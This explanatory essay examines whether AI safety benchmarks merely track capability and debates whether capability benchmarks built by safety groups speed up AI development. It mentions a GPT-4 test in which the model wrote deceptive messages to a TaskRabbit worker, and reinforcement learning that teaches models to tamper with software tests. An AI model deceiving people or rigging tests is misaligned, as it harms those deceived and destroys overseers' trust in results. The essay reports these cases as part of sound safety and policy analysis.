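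The evidence about agents is less clear. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found preliminary signs on several benchmarks that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. But 24 of the 40 agent behaviour benchmarks it classified measure only safety, so a reader can't tell from them whether a cautious agent is also useful.

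*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared several agent benchmarks on 18 models, using GPQA as one of its measures of capability. The benchmarks included R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise risky behaviour in records of agents at work, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. These two had seemed to rank a smaller set of models in opposite orders, but the opposition disappeared with all 18. A principal component analysis grouped capability with some of the safety scores and against AgentHarm, but leaving out Meta's models changed this pattern. The forum commenter had pointed out this weakness in 2024, and 18 models are still too few to avoid it.

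Newer studies also suggest that safety may not be a single quantity that can correlate with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that it took three factors to describe 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. One factor was mainly strictness about refusing requests. Models that did well on HarmBench, a test of resisting harmful requests, tended to do badly on a test of whether they refuse harmless ones. TruthfulQA belonged to another factor, which was almost unrelated to strictness. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the safety results, whereas in 2024 one component explained 70.8% of the variation in chat models' capability scores.

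*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and reached a similar result. Among benchmarks meant to measure the same concept, those for capabilities tend to rank models similarly, but those for safety often don't. The researchers didn't treat this as proof of bad design, since a concept such as fairness may have several parts. But a developer can't infer much about one fairness benchmark from another's low correlation with capabilities.

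A benchmark can also be independent of capability and still provide little information about harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers had defined in advance. They also found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates and only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm.

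Yu and colleagues suggested multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often people make it. Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates look similar for test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%). In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 involved hate or toxicity. By this formula, the model would comply with 11 harmful requests about self-harm per million conversations and 69 hateful or toxic ones, a sixfold difference. Neither estimate depends on whether the benchmark correlates with capability.

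Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, accepted the 2024 finding that safety scores often follow capability, and proposed measuring people's performance instead of models'. Their *harmful capability uplift* is people's performance on a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with an AI system's help, divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. If volunteers complete 10% of the steps with ordinary tools and 50% with the system, the uplift is 5. These experiments can take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggested using past ones to work out how changes in benchmark scores predict changes in uplift, and then estimating new models' uplift from their scores. A benchmark that closely follows general capability could be among the most useful for making these estimates.

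## The dispute over capability benchmarks built by safety organisations, 2023–2026

A safety organisation that publishes a benchmark of general ability can't defend it by showing a low capabilities correlation, because the benchmark's scores are supposed to correlate with ability. It has to argue that people need to know how capable AI systems have become, and that this knowledge justifies any acceleration in AI development the benchmark causes. Several organisations took that position between 2023 and 2026, including the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Hendrycks, had co-written the capabilities-externalities test.

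### How evaluation could itself cause harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) urged AI developers to test their models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, such as hacking or weapons design, and for any tendency to use those abilities harmfully. It recommended delaying or halting a training run if the results were sufficiently alarming. Its 21 authors, who included Christiano and Kokotajlo, worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits. The paper also described four ways evaluation work could make things worse.

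Evaluators might spread dangerous abilities or speed up their development. A published result can show that a new kind of attack is possible, which may attract investment in it. Shevlane and colleagues repeated a remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it could work at all. Anyone can train a model on a published dataset of dangerous tasks. Evaluators also have to use clever prompts or extra training to bring out a model's abilities, and malicious users can copy the methods that work. Some evaluators train a dangerous model to study it, which can resemble experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

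Another hazard is that a company that sees a rival's high scores may rush its release or cut safety work to catch up. Scores on dangerous abilities can reveal which company is ahead, since they often rise with general ability. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that companies tell each other promptly about alignment problems, but report a dangerous ability only once it passes a threshold, which the companies could set high.

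If developers train models to pass a safety test, the test stops measuring risk, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests without being clean on the road. Keeping some tests private helps prevent this. Evaluators can also do harm during a test. In one test of GPT-4, evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

Most of this concerns dangerous abilities, but those are hard to separate from general ones. The paper lists long-term planning and AI development as dangerous capabilities, while Hendrycks and Woodside had listed planning, research and self-improvement as general capabilities. The competition hazard applies to any capability score, including one for mathematics or office work.

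### Humanity's Last Exam

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI asked experts for questions that they would be impressed to see an AI system answer. In CAIS's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers explained that leading models had reached the top of the most popular tests, including MMLU, so these tests no longer measured progress well. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, as well as authorship of the resulting paper. They refused questions related to weapons of mass destruction, cyberweapons or virology.

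Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) released 2,500 questions as *Humanity's Last Exam* and kept a private set to check whether models had just learned the public answers. Each question has a short or multiple-choice answer that a computer can grade. The researchers favoured mathematics problems because they test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas", a description close to a definition of general capability. The team meant the exam to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point and to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind.

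The exam would get much the same ticks as MMLU on the x-risk sheet of 2022. It also measures calibration, which Hendrycks and Woodside had counted as a safety goal. At release, every model tested had a calibration error above 70%, because they gave wrong answers with high confidence. But the headline score is accuracy, which better calibration doesn't raise.

Scores started low partly because the team rejected questions that existing models answered correctly, a method also used for TruthfulQA. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and its answers vary between attempts. It gets about 200 right, and the organisers discard those questions. On a second attempt at the other 800, it would get about 160 right, so its score would rise from zero to 20% without any improvement in the model. The real effect must have been smaller, since older models still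 scored under 10% on the finished exam.

*ReThinker* (2026), which introduces a reasoning method, reports that Grok 4, a 2025 model, scored about 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). By late 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had replaced the original exam in its main index with a set called HLE-Diamond. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original among "legacy evaluations".

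### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written several hundred original problems for it, with answers that a program can check. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch published only a few samples, so that models couldn't learn the rest from the web. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 a contractor complained on a safety forum that many of the mathematicians had written their problems without knowing this, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with contributors. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the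 launch of o3, that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was setting some aside as an independent check. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, although the model, the problem set and the amount of computation differed from those in OpenAI's test.

The complaint was mainly about honesty, but the arrangement also bears on externalities. Publishers of capability benchmarks often promise to keep the questions private, and here OpenAI, a leading developer, had access to them. OpenAI could have kept its promise not to train on the questions and still benefited, because developers can use a hard, reliable test to compare training methods. A company that pays for a test presumably expects some use from it, even if part of that use is publicity.

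The host of a podcast discussion among Epoch AI staff described FrontierMath as approaching saturation within a year or two of its release. A saturated test can no longer separate the best models because they all score so high. Epoch has since built *FrontierMath: Open Problems* from questions that no mathematician has solved. Each contributor writes a program that can recognise a correct solution. Solving one of these problems is a small mathematical discovery, so the benchmark directly rewards research ability.

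### The Remote Labor Index

CAIS and Scale AI next tested AI on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Each project includes a client's brief, the files needed to complete it, and the result a professional produced. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5, and the projects cost over $140,000 in total. Open Philanthropy had asked for this kind of test in 2023.

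People grade the results, because no program can yet do it reliably. They compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about six projects.

Mazeika and colleagues also defined "autoflation", the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole bundle when buyers choose the cheapest acceptable option for each project:

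autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

For example, suppose people do one project for $200 and another for $800, and an agent can complete only the first, for $5. Autoflation is then 1 − 805/1,000, or 19.5%.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had an automation rate of 41.3%, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the test set hasn't changed, Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 95 projects.

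The builders were more careful about access than they had been with the exam. They keep 230 projects private and have published only ten, along with the code for the grading platform. Human grading is slow, which makes the benchmark awkward to use as an automatic reward in training. But the paper also explains how to collect such material. The team bought existing work samples from freelancers for an average of $41 each, or about $22,500 for the first 550. Any developer could do the same on a much larger scale, though developers may have thought of this without the paper.

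| Benchmark | What outsiders can get | Grading | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions with answers | Automatic | Older models under 10% | Grok 4: about 25% |
| FrontierMath | A few samples, but OpenAI had access to most problems | Automatic | Under 2% | o3: about 25% in OpenAI's test, 10% in Epoch's |
| Remote Labor Index | 10 of 240 projects and the platform's code | By people | 2.5% | Claude Fable 5.2: 41.3% |

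Cotra had worried that benchmarks might have side effects such as attracting investment and helping researchers refine their methods. The Remote Labor Index seems the most likely to attract investment, since it measures in dollars what agents can earn. Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are better suited to helping researchers refine their methods.

### Why rising scores don't settle the matter

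The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose by 38.8 percentage points in about a year. As with ImageNet-A, how much publication contributed depends on what would have happened otherwise, in this case if CAIS and Scale AI had built the test and kept it secret. If agents would have reached 40% anyway, publication contributed 1.3 points, but if they would have reached only 20%, it contributed 21.3. Nobody can observe what would have happened without publication, and both guesses fit the published scores equally well.

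Timing provides a little evidence about whether the three benchmarks sped up AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. All three benchmarks came out later, so none of them can have started the acceleration, though they could have added to it. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The index is also weak evidence because Epoch calculates it from benchmark scores. If developers started training harder for the sort of task that benchmarks contain, the index would speed up more than ability in general.

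It is no easier to isolate a benchmark's effect by comparing companies. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These scores don't show that paying for FrontierMath put OpenAI ahead in mathematics, because a company that cares about mathematics will probably both pay for a mathematics benchmark and train its models to do mathematics, and would then lead whether or not the benchmark helped.

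### The case against building them

Critics writing on safety forums in 2025 and early 2026 argued that a safety researcher who writes a harder benchmark is doing a necessary part of capabilities research, whatever the motive. For more than a decade, machine learning researchers have improved their systems by trying changes and keeping the ones that raised a benchmark score. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer shows which changes help, and researchers need a harder one.

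A benchmark could help developers in more than one way, and the difference affects how its builders should release it. With a set of questions about quantum physics, for example, developers might train a model on the questions, which could improve its reasoning or merely teach it some trivia. Or they might leave the questions out of training and use the scores to choose between methods, which works only if the model hasn't memorised the answers. Keeping the test set private stops developers from training on it and prevents memorisation, so any developer that can have its models scored repeatedly can still use the scores to compare methods.

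The critics also doubted the benefits of these benchmarks. In their experience, when safety researchers raise concerns about a new result, the people with power ignore them. Politicians seemed more likely to react to an accident or to something they can see, such as a model that writes good code. A new leaderboard also gives companies something to compete over and investors a reason to fund the competition. Some compared evaluation writers to the scientists whom cigarette companies used to create doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, though others found the comparison unfair because the evidence about cigarettes was much stronger.

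Most critics objected less to tests of specifically harmful knowledge, such as WMDP, because developers have little reason to advertise progress on them. They were uneasy about tests of automated AI research and objected most to Humanity's Last Exam because it is the most general of these benchmarks.

### The case for building them

Defenders replied that any rule to slow or restrict AI needs a threshold, and a threshold needs a measurement. Many officials would support strict rules if they thought AI would become very powerful, but don't expect it to. They could more easily support a law that takes effect only when models reach a given score than one that takes effect now. Published tests also let people who predict rapid progress record their predictions in advance, so that others can check how often they were right. Many people in the technology industry still thought AI was a fad, and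 seeing models pass a hard test might change their minds.

The defenders expected public benchmarks to cause little acceleration because, they argued, AI companies have their own internal tests and a public one mainly informs everybody else. The FrontierMath contract counts against this claim, their most important factual one, because a company with all the tests it needed would have had less reason to pay for another. Using benchmarks to convince sceptical officials also has a drawback, because the same demonstrations can convince sceptical investors.

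Some defenders add that someone else would build the benchmark anyway. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), for example, introduced a commercial test of eleven valuable fields, on which the best model scored 12%. Others argue that measurement helps safety more than it helps capabilities, because developers already know of many weaknesses to work on, while governments have few other ways to learn what models can do.

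Epoch's staff made a more general argument in their podcast. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks there, accepted that hard tests now cost far more to build, but thought they were also becoming more valuable, because what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful. He said that if models had mastered every existing test, the one team with a harder test would have something extremely valuable. Greg Burnham, who leads the team, thought even a test that models pass on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

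These are good replies to people who think benchmarks have become a waste of money. They don't answer the critics on the forums, because Adamczewski and Burnham weighed the costs in money and time, while the critics object to the benchmarks because they work. Governments would value a team's test if it were the only unsaturated one, but developers would want it at least as much.

Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, illustrates the overlap between tests and training exercises. Epoch developed it with the evaluation group METR. An AI system has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can experiment with. The programs range from tiny utilities to about 100,000 lines of code, and the system can check its progress against the original. By the time of the podcast, models could already do many tasks that Adamczewski had expected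 to stay hard. An exact goal, automatic checking and adjustable difficulty make a task very good for testing models, and would also make it good for training them.

### Evidence that benchmarks steer development

The clearest evidence concerns an older benchmark, Hendrycks's MATH, which a leading developer, OpenAI, used as training material for research on mathematical reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution, using problems from MATH that included 4,500 of its 5,000 test problems. They kept the other 500 for testing, and those became a standard test called MATH-500, which Artificial Analysis now also lists as a legacy evaluation.

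Researchers have used Humanity's Last Exam to judge new methods, which is the use that worried the critics. *SCOPE* (2025) used it to test a way of making agents more effective by revising their prompts, and *ReThinker* used it to test a way of making models reconsider their answers. These papers don't establish that the exam sped up progress in AI capabilities, because the researchers could have used other hard benchmarks.

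Google researchers openly stated such an aim for their own benchmark. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) assembled 544 questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. The five best models averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. The team wrote that companies need tests with which to "measure and raise the reliability floor". Researchers who work for a developer would be expected to want higher scores, but their statement describes how developers use benchmarks.

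METR's study of Anthropic offers weaker evidence that benchmarks influence what developers train for. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that capability scores had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its rivals may tune their models to benchmarks more than it does. Only the second explanation would show such an influence, and METR had not established it.

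These sources are good evidence that published benchmarks influence what researchers work on, but much weaker evidence that benchmarks bring powerful AI closer. A team that tunes its method on a new benchmark instead of another test does not necessarily make faster progress, and none of the sources measures how much time a benchmark saved.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

By late 2026 AI companies were deciding which measurements were too helpful to publish. METR, originally the evaluations team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It saw internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

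METR published that conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could say whether its findings depended on what was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material removed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

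Anthropic's reason for the redactions gives the critics some support, since the company accepts that information gathered to assess risk can help competitors. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and it could have given the same reason whether it was worried about safety or market share. The redacted material included details of how Anthropic trains its models, which a rival could use far more directly than a benchmark score. The redactions are therefore weak evidence on whether publishing a benchmark like Humanity's Last Exam does harm.

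The same assessment gave the defenders one of their best examples. Cotra, who had led Open Philanthropy's call for capability benchmarks and by then worked at METR, compared it with Anthropic's safety policy. She concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Much of the public evidence came from a version of Epoch's index, which is built from capability benchmarks. In 2023 she had hoped that such tests would be useful in roughly this way.

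Some measurements avoid the problem because they contain no test for a model to pass. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the company report how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. A rival might learn something about Anthropic's strategy from these figures, but couldn't train a model on them.

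### Kaplan's objection to a limit on perplexity

Soon after METR's report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal figures for a measure called perplexity. It shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the word or word fragment that actually comes next at each of N places, its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

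perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives the right fragments probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, and lower is better for both. It is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the industry's urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

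Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and whose effects loss doesn't measure.

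Kaplan also thought companies could easily game the number by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones.

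His remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever earns the reward, so if a badly designed training environment rewards it for passing software tests, it may learn to tamper with the tests. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments, and Kaplan said there was evidence that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore shift work to a riskier method. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, raises the related worry that companies would spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train.

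Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress such a limit would miss. It compares reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It would probably do less, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more money into everything else.

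Larsen and colleagues would adopt the limit anyway, since slower progress is still worth having and companies could add to the standard later. They were more worried that developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then advance very quickly if somebody lifted or broke the limit. Besides loss, Kaplan wanted to track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking capability would take a steady supply of benchmarks that the strongest models haven't yet mastered.
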